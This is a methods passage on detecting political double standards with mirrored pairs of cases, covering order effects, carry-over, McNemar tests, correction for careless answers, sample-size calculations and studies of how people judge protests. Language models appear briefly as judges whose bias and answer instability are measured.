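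In their first study, people who had already judged restrictions on speech they opposed were then less harsh about restrictions on speech they supported, and the reverse also held. In the next two studies, each person judged two versions of a scenario that differed only in the ideological direction of the speech. People judged the first version according to their politics, then judged the second to match their first verdict. Two people with the same politics could therefore give opposite answers about the same speaker, depending on which speaker they had judged first.

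Eftedal and Thomsen then asked about the principle itself. People broadly supported giving both sides of a contested issue equal speech rights, even with no particular case in view. They cared much less about being consistent when most people regarded the speech as too extreme. A judge might therefore give matching verdicts about immigration talks but feel free to treat two speakers differently if one of them seems too extreme, and political opponents often disagree about which speakers are too extreme.

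Bias can also persist in less extreme cases. *Speaking Out of Both Sides of Their Mouths* (Crawford, Kay and Duke, 2015) compared the two designs directly with 410 participants, more than ten times as many as in the footbridge study. Liberals and conservatives both favoured the people they sympathised with, and this bias was weaker but still present when they judged both versions. Neither group's verdicts were more biased than the other's, although liberals said they were more strongly motivated to avoid prejudice against people with opposing politics. In ratings of prejudice, liberals showed more bias than conservatives.

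These results are easier to reconcile if the norm of equal treatment is stronger for race than for politics. Nearly everyone in the footbridge study agreed that race should not count, so a student who noticed the changed name knew what fairness required. People are less sure that they owe a political opponent the same treatment as an ally, and some reject equal treatment on principle. In *Expression at the edge*, a study of students' views on campus speech during the Gaza crisis, 64% favoured greater protection for historically marginalised groups. A student who holds that view can judge two similar protests differently and openly defend doing so.

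Eftedal and Thomsen concluded that many people try to conceal their bias from others and perhaps from themselves. Order effects alone cannot establish that. A person who wants to look fair will align the second verdict with the first, but so will someone who had not thought about fairness until seeing the second version. Letting both revise the first verdict might distinguish them, since someone who has just recognised a principle has a reason to reconsider that verdict.

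### Letting judges reconsider

In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and later rated them all again. In the first round, 62% of the paired ratings were inconsistent, whereas ratings in the footbridge study were almost perfectly consistent. But any difference between two ratings counted as inconsistent, and the average difference was only about one step on the scale. The equivalence may also have been harder to see than in the footbridge study, where students read the same dilemma twice with different names.

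The researchers divided the participants into three groups for the second round. One group saw the cases on separate screens again, and another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. The third group also saw both cases together, but first had to review their earlier ratings and say whether these were consistent. The percentages in the table's first row are shares of the initially inconsistent pairs, and the second row shows how much the total difference between paired ratings fell.

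| | Separate screens | One screen | One screen after a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs made fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Average reduction in inconsistency | 23% | 38% | 48% |

People were clearly more consistent when they saw both cases at once than when they saw them separately. The explicit check, which asked people about their own consistency, may have helped a little more, but the difference was not statistically significant. This weakly supports the view that many people correct themselves because they notice a problem, since anyone mainly concerned with appearances should have responded strongly to the question. Yet about a quarter of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly the same even when both cases were on one screen, and some participants admitted to an inconsistency but did not correct it.

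Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* that people were better at recognising inconsistency in other people's moral judgements than in their own. Participants spent longer examining other people's answers, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the difference. Making them accountable for their judgements had no effect. A researcher who wants to know whether judges see the two versions as alike could therefore ask them to review a stranger's pair of verdicts.

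### What happens when surveys ask twice

Political scientists have recently become much less worried about asking people the same question twice. In 2021 Scott Clifford and two colleagues compared designs in six experiments, found no significant distortion from repeated questions, and recommended repeating them whenever possible. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested this advice by running six well-known experiments with 13,163 American adults in three samples, randomly assigning each person to answer once or twice.

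Repetition reduced the measured effects by about 20% on average. It also cut the standard errors roughly in half, which would otherwise take about four times as many people. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions for most research, because a precise estimate that is slightly too small will usually be closer to the truth than an unbiased but very noisy one.

One of their experiments resembles a mirrored pair. People answered a question about affirmative action for women, one about affirmative action for racial minorities, or both, and they supported the policy more for women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was about 0.09 in all three samples when people answered only one question. When they answered both, it was 0.08 in two samples and 0.05 in the third, though none of these reductions was clearly significant on its own. People who had just supported the policy for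 one group evidently did not feel obliged to support it equally for the other.

The average reduction of 20% is a poor guide to a pair of questions about political rivals, because most of the six experiments varied something that does not call for even-handedness, such as a fact about the foreign aid budget or the description of a spending programme as "welfare". By contrast, the gap between unions and businesses shrank by nearly 90% in the American poll of 1947, and the liberals' preference between Chip and Tyrone disappeared.

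Asking people the same question twice can enlarge an effect. In *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, McDonald and Hanmer (2023) measured how arguments changed support for two policies. An argument about corrupt officials in Washington, D.C. lowered support for making the city a state by 2 percentage points when people answered only after reading it, and by 9 points when they had also answered beforehand. For government negotiation of drug prices, a warning about reduced access to new drugs lowered support by 23 points when people answered once and by 51 when they answered twice. McDonald and Hanmer suggest that people took the second question as an invitation to change their minds. Judges have less reason to take it that way in a mirrored pair, because no new argument comes between the questions. But an introduction like "now consider a different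 case" could encourage them to look for differences.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, showed exactly what goes wrong when researchers pool first and second answers. Let τ be the effect of swapping the sides, which the gap in first answers measures correctly. Seeing the first version may also change a person's answer to the second, which statisticians call carry-over. If the average carry-over differs by δ between the two orders, then:

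- gap in first answers = τ
- gap in second answers = τ + δ
- average of the two = τ + δ/2

Carry-over does no harm when it is the same in both orders, because δ is then zero. The norm of even-handedness makes this a bad assumption for mirrored pairs, though it is often reasonable elsewhere. Suppose judges who see only one version rate the congenial one two points higher than the uncongenial one, and each judge in a same-judge study gives the second version the same rating as the first. Judges who see the congenial version second then give it the low rating they gave the uncongenial one, and judges who see the uncongenial version second give it the high one. The gap in second answers is −2 points, δ is −4, and the average of the two gaps is zero. The pooled result therefore shows no bias even though every first rating was biased. The liberals in the footbridge study came very close to this,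 with a gap of 0.64 in first answers, −0.70 in second answers and −0.03 on average.

Researchers often test whether δ differs from zero and pool the answers if they find no significant difference. Liu and Zhang advise against using this test to decide whether to pool. In a study of 453 people who answered about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale, the first answers alone could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.20 points, but the test could reliably detect only carry-over differences of at least 0.34. With a true difference of 0.19, testing first and pooling if the result was not significant produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 43% of the time.

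They recommend instead reporting how large the carry-over difference, δ, would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In eight papers with significant pooled results, δ would have had to be 1.17 times the pooled estimate on average, but the estimated δ averaged only 0.35 times the pooled estimate. Most such findings therefore look safe. The same may not hold for political rivals, because in the 1947 donation poll δ was 17 percentage points and the pooled estimate was 1.3.

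### Choosing a design

A separate-judge design measures how people treat each side when nothing reminds them of the other. It is the better test for bias in ordinary decisions, because a police chief dealing with a sit-in, or a person judging an AI debate about one, usually sees only one version of the case. But it can reveal a double standard only in a group. If conservatives who read about one protest are more lenient than conservatives who read about its counterpart, no individual conservative has contradicted himself, since each judged only one protest.

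Showing both versions to one judge tests whether that person will treat the two sides differently when they can compare them directly. Different verdicts are fairly strong evidence that the judge sees a difference between the sides, or at least that any wish to be consistent was too weak to hide one, although carelessness can produce the same result. The judge can then explain the difference, and may have a good reason for it. Matching verdicts are much weaker evidence of fairness because, according to *Forget the Folk*, a paper on judgements about free will, people's reluctance to answer the same question differently may prevent a researcher from finding any bias.

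Researchers can get much of the benefit of both designs by giving everyone both versions in random order (counterbalancing). The first verdicts then form a complete separate-judge study, regardless of what follows. Judges should not know that a second version is coming, or they may start comparing the cases before they answer. Researchers also need to analyse the first verdicts separately, because counterbalancing alone is not enough, as the repeated-ratings example shows. This analysis loses the extra precision of having two verdicts from each judge, so researchers have to recruit enough people to detect the effect from one verdict each.

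Jordan and colleagues found no benefit from putting other items, up to about twenty of them, between repeated questions, though this might be expected to help people forget their first answer. Each extra item reduced the measured effect by about a further 1.4% of the average effect. They are cautious about this result because the items in between included other experiments with repeated questions. Some of their other evidence suggests that memory matters. When the same question came before and after new information, the effects shrank by about half among people who knew whether their answer had changed, and hardly at all among people who didn't know. They warn that this comparison may be misleading, since people who notice a change in their answers may differ from others in other ways.

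A delay of days or weeks between the two versions might work better than a few minutes of filler, but some people will not come back, and news events may change the views of those who do. A mirrored pair is also more memorable than a question about spending, so someone who has read about thirty people blocking the door of a passport office may well recognise the scene a week later. Language models are easier to test because a researcher can put each version to the model in a fresh conversation.

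The second verdict is still worth collecting when the order is random and the first verdicts can be analyzed on their own. A researcher could put the second version on a later page, then show both versions and verdicts on one screen and let the judge revise either verdict. If a judge changes the first verdict to match the second, the comparison has made him reconsider how lenient or severe he was at first. If he keeps two different verdicts, the researcher can ask why and test whether he applies the same reason to another pair where it would help the other side.

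## Scoring the answers: separating bias from noise and from a stronger case

Judges may accept one version of a mirrored pair more often than the other because they favour the side it benefits. They may also find it the stronger case regardless of their politics, and some answer carelessly. When the verdicts are yes or no and the judges fall into two political camps, a researcher can partly separate these influences with little more than subtraction.

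Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning people judge the sit-in at the passport office, and each person sees one version. The protesters want abortion to stay legal in the left-favouring version and want it banned in the right-favouring one. The results in this table are invented.

| Judges | Accept the left-favouring protest | Accept the right-favouring protest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 70% | 50% | a_L = 20 points |
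| Right-leaning | 45% | 55% | a_R = −10 points |

Both differences are the left-favouring share minus the right-favouring share, so the right-leaning judges, who prefer their own side, have a negative one. Two effects follow:

- congeniality effect = (a_L − a_R)/2 = (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points
- version effect = (a_L + a_R)/2 = (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points

Subtracting one difference from the other removes any effect the two camps share, while adding them removes any effect that moves the camps equally in opposite directions. On average, judges are 15 points more likely to accept a protest that serves their own side, and the two camps together are 5 points more likely to accept the one that favours the left. A researcher who questioned only left-leaning people would have found a 20-point gap and might have called all of it bias.

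In their experiment with detective stories, Liu and colleagues scored AI debates in much the same way. They gave a manipulative style of argument sometimes to one debater and sometimes to its opponent. Their measure is half the difference between the first debater's estimated chance of winning with the style and its chance when the opponent has it:

Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, β is the effect of the style, and α is the first debater's advantage when neither side uses the style. Including α keeps a debater's stronger case from being counted as an effect of the style.

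### Why one pair cannot rank the two camps

It is tempting to read the table as showing that the left is twice as biased as the right, 20 points against 10. But let *s* be the amount by which the left-favouring version is really the stronger case, and let b_L and b_R be each camp's bias towards its own side. Then:

- a_L = s + b_L
- a_R = s − b_R

These are two equations with three unknowns, and many combinations fit them.

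| Strength of the left-favouring case (s) | Bias on the left (b_L) | Bias on the right (b_R) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| −10 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 30 |

Every row produces the same four percentages. In the first row, the camps are equally biased and the left has a slightly better case. In the second, the cases are equally strong and the left is more biased. The average bias is 15 points in every row, so one pair of questions can measure it, but it cannot show how the bias divides between the camps, however many judges answer. Measuring the average also assumes that *s* is the same for everyone. If the camps sincerely give different weight to a relevant fact, part of that disagreement will look like bias.

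Real studies show how misleading one topic can be. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected 51 experiments in which American liberals and conservatives judged closely matched information. They expressed each camp's bias as a correlation, which is positive when the camp favours its own side. Four of the samples came from one paper by MacCoun and Paletz, in which people assessed scientific evidence about different policies. The last two columns of the table give approximate values, calculated by applying the two formulas to the published correlations. A positive version effect means both camps leaned towards the liberal version.

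| Topic | Liberals' bias | Conservatives' bias | Congeniality effect | Version effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | .27 | −.25 | .01 | .26 |
| Capital punishment | .41 | .19 | .30 | .11 |
| Medical marijuana | .52 | .60 | .56 | −.04 |
| Education policy | .18 | .32 | .25 | −.07 |

Liberals appeared strongly biased on gun control alone, and conservatives appeared biased against their own side. A simpler explanation is that both camps found the evidence for the liberal conclusion more convincing and neither favoured its own side much. Someone with only the education sample would have concluded that conservatives were more biased than liberals.

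Ditto and colleagues also calculated the difference in bias between the camps in each study. For gun control it is −.26, which is the version effect with its sign reversed, and in the other three samples the two figures are also close in size. The same number can therefore reflect a difference in bias or a difference in the strength of the cases, and a single study can't show which.

One solution is to measure *s* separately by asking people who have no stake in the dispute. If neutral judges accept the left-favouring protest 60% of the time and the right-favouring one 55% of the time, *s* is 5 and the camps are equally biased. If they accept both equally often, *s* is 0 and the left is more biased. Such judges are hard to find, though. People who call themselves moderate may still lean one way on abortion, and people who have no view may not read carefully. Small errors in *s* also matter.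 The difference in bias between the camps is a_L + a_R − 2s, so a 5-point error in *s* shifts it by 10 points.

A writer can remove some of the problem beforehand by crossing the details. For example, if a courthouse and a passport office may not be quite equivalent, the writer can produce four texts in which each side blocks each building. Any difference between the buildings then affects both sides equally on average. Crossing does not remove differences between the causes themselves.

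The other solution is to use many pairs and hope that their imbalances cancel. Suppose *s* averages zero across all the pairs a researcher might write, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one pair, this variation alone gives the comparison between the camps a standard error of 20 points. Using sixteen pairs reduces that error to 5 points and using a hundred reduces it to 2, but adding judges does not reduce it.

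Across their 51 studies, Ditto and colleagues found an average difference between the camps of only .009 (95% confidence interval −.020 to .038). Researchers dispute whether the imbalances cancelled out. Baron and Jost objected in *False Equivalence* (2019) that researchers had chosen the issues and materials for purposes other than comparing the camps, and that these choices tended to hide asymmetries. Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that a fair comparison has to give both sides similar motives and equal opportunity to show bias. They also doubted that anyone could define the full population of political issues, which a representative sample would require. That is a reasonable defence of the studies, but it also means the average describes the topics psychologists happened to pick. The average is good evidence against a large, general difference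 between the camps, but weaker evidence that there is no difference.

### Two verdicts from each judge

When each judge answers both versions, the researcher can count how many judges gave each pair of answers, as well as compare percentages. Suppose 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning judges answer both versions (these counts are also invented).

| | Accept the uncongenial version | Reject the uncongenial version | Total |
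|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the congenial version | 70 | 55 | 125 |
| Reject the congenial version | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

Of the 200 judges, 120 give both protests the same verdict, 55 accept only their own side's protest, and 25 accept only the other side's. The net bias is (55 − 25)/200, or 15 points, which is also the gap between the 62.5% who accept their own side's protest and the 47.5% who accept the other side's.

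This figure equals the congeniality effect only because the camps are the same size. Suppose instead that 150 of the 200 judges lean left, nobody is biased, and everyone is 20 points more likely to accept the left-favouring version. That version is congenial to three quarters of the judges, so the calculation wrongly shows a net bias of 10 points. With unequal camps, the researcher should calculate a_L and a_R separately and then use the formula.

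Quinn McNemar introduced the standard significance test for such a table in 1947. If the judges are unbiased, a mismatch is as likely to go one way as the other, and 80 mismatches should divide like 80 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of mismatch, divided by their total:

(55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 900/80 = 11.25

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of 11.25 or higher less than once in a thousand times. The 120 matched judges don't affect the statistic, but they do affect the size of the estimated bias, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5 to 23.5 points. Any carry-over from the first version to the second affects these counts, so the first verdicts still need a separate analysis.

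The coin-toss calculation above is an approximation, and when there are few mismatches, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had the problem only afterwards and one had it only before. The approximate test gives p = .034 and the exact test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities themselves, gives p = .070, so only the approximate result is significant.

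Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For the children that is .070 − .031 = .039. They checked the methods in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, while the approximate test's rate did in 29% of the scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%. The exact test was so conservative that it often missed real differences, and they advise against reporting it.

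### What careless answers do

Some mismatches have nothing to do with politics. An unbiased judge might give the opposite of his considered answer 10% of the time because he misreads the question or clicks the wrong box. His verdicts will fail to match whenever exactly one of the two answers flips, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. A researcher who used the mismatch rate to measure hypocrisy would give this judge a score of 18%. But half of his mismatches favour his own side and half favour the other, so his net bias, measured by the signed difference, is zero.

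That reassurance holds only if judges are equally careless about both versions. Suppose everybody's considered view is the same for both sides, and 80% would accept either protest. People may read the uncongenial version with less interest, so suppose their answers flip 20% of the time on that version and 10% of the time on the congenial one. Then 74% will appear to accept the congenial protest and 68% the uncongenial one, a six-point gap that looks like bias even though nobody holds a double standard.

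Even equal noise does some harm, because it hides part of a real bias. If each answer flips with probability τ, then:

observed difference = (1 − 2τ) × true difference

With τ at 10%, an observed net bias of 15 points corresponds to a true one of 15/0.8, or about 19 points.

A researcher can estimate τ by asking an identical question twice. Two answers to the same question agree if neither flips or both do, so the share that agree is 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). Solving for τ gives:

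τ = ½[1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)]

If 82% of the repeated answers agree, the square root is 0.8 and τ is 10%. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) developed this correction in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. It was designed for surveys in which people choose between two options, such as political candidates, each described by several randomly varied features. They reran eight published studies and asked people to make the first choice again a few moments later. Only 73% to 81% of the answers agreed, depending on the study. When simpler questions about party and policy were repeated after about a week, 87% to 97% of the answers agreed.

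None of Clayton and colleagues' 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition, but a sit-in at a passport office is easier to remember than a table of candidates' features. People who recognise a repeated question may repeat their first answer, which makes them look more reliable than they are and leads the researcher to correct too little for noise. Rewording the question can make it harder to recognise, but may also change some answers.

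Rewording matters a good deal for language models. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that changing a patient's gender in a medical case altered a model's answers, but harmless paraphrases altered them nearly as often. Without the paraphrases, a researcher might have mistaken ordinary instability for sensitivity to gender. Repeating the same prompt gives a lower estimate of noise, because only the random sampling of the model's words varies. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that such repetition moved the results by 1.1 percentage points on average in a set of triage dilemmas, while the influences under study moved them by 15.

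A model may be biased even if its mismatch rate is no higher than the noise. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of AI agents in medicine, shows that a shift of δ in the probability of an answer adds only δ² to the expected mismatch rate. If a model accepts the congenial protest 55% of the time and the uncongenial one 45% of the time, with each answer independent of the last, its verdicts differ in 50.5% of pairs, compared with 49.5% when it answers the same version twice. A signed difference of ten percentage points therefore raises the mismatch rate by only one point.

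It is therefore better to check which way the mismatches go. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) does this with language models that judge whether a passage is biased. It adds noise to the text, counts how often a model switches from "no bias" to a biased side and how often it switches back, and tests whether the two are equally common. This comparison needs judges that could move in either direction. One model answered "no bias" 89% of the time and another named a side 98% of the time, so each made too few switches of one kind to study. Similarly, a human judge who forbids every protest cannot be any stricter with his opponents.

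### Why one person needs many pairs

Of the 200 judges who answered both versions, 55 accepted only the protest by their own side. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip (τ = 10%), some of them did so by accident. The share of judges whose considered verdicts really differ is (observed mismatch − noise mismatch)/(1 − 2 × noise mismatch), or (0.40 − 0.18)/0.64, which is about 34%. The corrected net bias is 19 points, so about 27% of the judges really favour their own side and 8% favour the other. The 8% may be overcorrecting, or they may think the other side's version is the stronger case. About 12 of the 55 apparent partisans appear so only because of careless answers, but the table doesn't show which ones.

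Calling a particular person a hypocrite therefore requires many pairs. Suppose a judge favours his own side in about one pair in five, treats the sides alike in the rest, and gives flipped answers 10% of the time. He will accept only the congenial version in about 22% of pairs and only the uncongenial one in about 8%. A researcher needs roughly 100 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with McNemar's test. If the judge favours his own side in half of all pairs, about 22 pairs are enough. With a 5% error rate, a researcher who tests 200 unbiased people should still expect to wrongly accuse about five of favouring their own side, and about five more of favouring the other.

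Psychologists call a more general form of this problem the reliability paradox. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, which is harder when the word names a different colour. *Reliability and statistical power* explains that even a small sample shows this effect clearly, yet a person who is tested twice often gets quite different scores. *The reliability paradox* examines seven such tasks and finds that simply taking their reliability into account can change a study's conclusions. An effect that everyone shares equally is easy to find in an average but doesn't distinguish one person from another. If all judges had exactly the same 15-point bias, the differences between their scores would be entirely noise.

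More pairs make individual scores more reliable. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores on two single pairs, the reliability of a score based on *k* pairs is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), the Spearman–Brown formula. With an *r* of .05, it takes 76 pairs to reach a reliability of .80, a common target, and few people would sit through that many mirrored pairs without noticing what the test was about. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that reliability also improved with more trials in over 250 people, and that a stable measure of a person may need more than one session.

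### Scoring a set of graded acts

A researcher can describe one conflict and ask about many acts, from a march to a blockade to smashed windows, instead of writing dozens of stories. Reimer and colleagues did this with 25 acts and scored the answers with their item response model for yes-or-no verdicts. In the model, θ is the judge's leniency, β is the act's acceptability, and α is how sharply the act separates lenient judges from strict ones. The model estimates θ from all the answers together, giving more weight to acts with a higher α. A double standard is then a change in θ when only the protesters or their cause changes.

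Counting how many acts each judge accepts can distort comparisons of bias, because equal changes in leniency do not always produce equal changes in the count. In an invented example, five acts have β values of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and all have an α of 1. If a judge's θ rises from 0 to 0.5 when his own side is protesting, the expected number of acceptable acts rises from 2.50 to 2.92. If a very lenient judge's θ rises from 2 to 2.5, the number rises only from 4.05 to 4.32, because he already accepted most of the acts. Both judges' θ rises by the same amount, but the count makes the lenient judge look about a third less biased. This matters when comparing camps, since conservatives in Reimer and colleagues' experiments were generally less accepting of protest than progressives. The model corrects for the uneven scale but not for one side having a stronger case, so it cannot make a comparison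 based on one pair reliable.

A related method, the graded response model, handles answers on a scale such as "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always". It estimates a threshold for each step and the probability that a judge's answer reaches at least that step. Reimer and colleagues used it on the pretest ratings from which they chose their 25 acts. Their judges rated different acts, but can still be compared because the model places all the acts and people on one scale.

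Both models work best when a change of side affects all the acts alike. If judges treat the two causes equally except that they excuse one side's blockades, a single change in θ will represent that exception as a small shift across all the acts. Comparing the answers act by act would reveal that the difference is limited to blockades.

### How many judges a study needs

The number of judges depends mainly on the size of the bias the researcher hopes to detect. Let *d* be the congeniality effect as a proportion. For separate judges in four equal groups, with about half of them accepting each version, the total needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is:

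N = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.84/d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If each judge answers both versions, N is approximately 7.84m/d², where *m* is the share of judges whose two verdicts do not match. The table uses an *m* of 40%, as in the invented example, and rounds the results.

| Effect to detect | Separate judges | Same judges |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias of 15 points | 350 | 140 |
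| Average bias of 10 points | 780 | 310 |
| Average bias of 5 points | 3,100 | 1,250 |
| Camps differ in bias by 10 points | 3,100 | 1,250 |

A researcher who wants to draw conclusions from the first verdicts alone needs the larger sample sizes. Careless answers increase them further. If τ is 10%, a true bias of 15 points shows up as only 12, and the study with separate judges needs about 540 people.

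The last row assumes that the researcher somehow knows the two versions are equally strong. Even then, showing that one camp is more biased than the other, by 20 points versus 10, takes nine times as many people as showing that they are biased by 15 points on average. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that its standard error is twice that of the average effect. Doubling the standard error quadruples the number of people needed, and halving the effect quadruples it again, so an interaction half as large as the average effect takes 16 times as many people to detect.

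The congeniality effect is also an interaction, between the version and the judge's camp, so its size depends on how both camps judge. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives separate recommendations for interactions in which an effect reverses between groups and those in which it only weakens or disappears. If left-leaning and right-leaning judges each favour their own side by 15 points, 350 separate judges are enough. If the right-leaning judges favour neither side, the congeniality effect falls to 7.5 points and the study needs four times as many judges.

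Reimer and colleagues ran simulations based on the data from their first experiment, because no short formula covers a set of 25 acts analysed with an item response model. They found that 1,600 people, 200 in each of eight groups, would be enough to detect differences between conditions of about 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations.

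## Results in free-speech and protest cases

In a 2017 YouGov poll quoted by Reimer and colleagues, 59% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans said it was appropriate for Black athletes to protest against racist police violence by kneeling during the national anthem. The question had no mirrored version about a different cause, so the answers don't show whether Republicans objected to kneeling during the anthem or only to the athletes' cause. Experiments that include both versions have mostly found that people are more lenient towards their own side, but the difference ranges from undetectable to more than thirty percentage points. Some of that variation seems to depend on how much the question leaves open to interpretation.

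### One film with two captions

*They Saw a Protest*, the film experiment that Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues modelled on the football study, reports the largest effect. About 200 American adults played jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into a building. The protesters said they had only argued passionately. Both parties agreed that the key evidence was a video. According to a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law in the case forbade intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening anyone who wanted to enter or leave.

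Half the jurors were told that the protesters were outside a clinic, opposing abortion. The other half were told that the protesters were outside a campus recruitment office, opposing "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then kept openly gay people out of the US armed forces.

The film had to pass for either protest, which was hard to arrange, according to a post by the Cultural Cognition Project, because the two kinds of demonstration tend to attract people who look very different. The researchers got their chance in 2009, when the Westboro Baptist Church, a small group notorious for preaching hatred of gay people, visited Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a large crowd of counter-demonstrators. The researchers went through 90 minutes of footage and picked scenes that suited both stories. In a pretest, judges and lawyers believed whichever story they were told.

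Kahan and colleagues classified the jurors by cultural outlook, not party, using two scales. One runs from hierarchical (comfortable with ranks and traditional roles) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian (willing to put the group's needs first). The table shows the share of each group who said the protesters had blocked pedestrians.

| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment office | Difference (points) |
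|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | −35 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | 31 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | −21 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | 21 |

Hierarchical jurors saw more blocking when the protesters wanted gay people admitted to the military, and egalitarian jurors saw more when the protesters opposed abortion. For hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, who differ on both scales, the congeniality effect is (31 + 35)/2, or 33 points, and the version effect is (31 − 35)/2, or −2 points. For the other two groups, the figures are 21 and 0. The simplest explanation is that the two captions made equally strong cases and both sides were equally biased, although one pair of captions cannot prove this.

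If the groups were of similar size, each percentage is based on only about 25 people. The 33-point effect then has a standard error of about 9 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 50 points, which is a wide range but clearly above zero.

These jurors disagreed about facts, so a sincere belief in equal treatment would not have protected them from bias. American free-speech law lets the state punish only harms that do not depend on anyone disliking the message, such as threats and obstruction. Kahan and colleagues' results suggest that people are more likely to perceive those harms when they dislike the message.

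In 2011, the Supreme Court overturned a $5 million award to the family of a soldier whose funeral the Westboro church had picketed, because distress at a message is not a harm for which the law can award damages. A state might respond with a neutral-sounding ban on "intimidation" of mourners. Jurors would then have to decide whether the picketers had intimidated anyone, and the Cultural Cognition Project's post predicts that the jurors' opinions of the message would unconsciously guide their answer.

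The experiment recorded what people said they saw, which may differ from what they saw. Whether protesters "blocked" a pedestrian who could have walked round them depends partly on what the word means. Kahan and colleagues found similar patterns when they asked whether the protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces, where disagreement over a word's meaning is a less likely explanation. Still, a juror who remembers some screaming may choose not to report it if it helps the police. Asking for a count, such as how many pedestrians turned back, and paying participants for accuracy would leave less room for such misreporting. In a real trial, it would make little difference to the losing party whether jurors had deceived themselves or knowingly misreported what they saw.

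### Known acts and different causes

Reimer and colleagues described 25 acts in words, such as disrupting traffic by blocking roads, which left participants much less to perceive. They presented the list to 2,776 people in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. They expected people to be more lenient towards protesters of their own class, race or gender.

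Class and race made no such difference. Among 443 British participants, the average preference for protesters of one's own class was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% uncertainty interval from −0.20 to 0.20. The participants understood whose interests were at stake, since they said they would be more outraged by a bill that threatened jobs like their own. Among 1,600 Americans, half Black and half White, the average preference for protesters of one's own race was 0.01 standard deviations (−0.04 to 0.06), and it was not reliably larger among people who identified strongly with their race.

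In the experiment, White participants were slightly more accepting of all the protests than Black participants were. The poll on athletes kneeling in protest would have suggested the opposite, because 66% of Black Americans but only 29% of White Americans approved. That poll, however, covered only one cause.

#### Defunding the police

The American experiment took place in January 2021, after months of protests over police killings, and its protesters either supported or opposed defunding the police. Participants on only one ideological side appeared to judge the two protests differently. Reimer and colleagues measured system-justifying beliefs, such as the belief that society is generally fair. People who rejected these beliefs accepted more from protesters who wanted to defund the police than from those who opposed it, while people who held them found both protests equally unacceptable.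 A simple scale from liberal to conservative produced the same pattern.

The published estimates imply that people one standard deviation below the average in system-justifying beliefs preferred the pro-defunding protest by roughly 0.35 standard deviations, while people one standard deviation above it preferred the other protest by roughly 0.05. The two formulas give a congeniality effect of about 0.20 and a version effect of about 0.15. Equal bias on both sides would therefore have produced the same one-sided pattern if the pro-defunding protest was the stronger case by 0.15, so the pattern does not establish that only the left had a double standard.

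Before reading about any protesters, all participants read about the killings of Breonna Taylor and George Floyd, then a paragraph making the case for defunding the police. The case against got a single sentence, which only the participants assigned to that version saw. A strict mirrored pair would have given both arguments the same space or left both out.

Reimer and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Opposing a progressive cause may not be the same as supporting a conservative one, and their sample had few committed conservatives (63% of participants leaned liberal and 16% conservative). Conservatives may also object to disruptive protest whatever its cause. In that case they reject the question's premise, as some of Crawford's participants did with compulsory prayer.

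People who agreed with the protesters about police funding were only 0.14 standard deviations more accepting on average, which is not a reliable difference (interval −0.12 to 0.40). This counts against the idea that people simply excuse whatever helps a policy they favour, but the interval is too wide to rule it out.

#### Restricting abortion

For the last experiment, Reimer and colleagues chose a conservative cause, restricting abortion, and recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. They ran it in June 2022, when Americans expected the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had guaranteed access to abortion. When the Court did so on 24 June, they had to stop early, with 733 usable participants. Conservatives were 0.24 standard deviations more accepting of the 25 acts when the protesters supported abortion restrictions than when they opposed them, while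 liberals were 0.90 standard deviations more accepting when the protesters opposed the restrictions.

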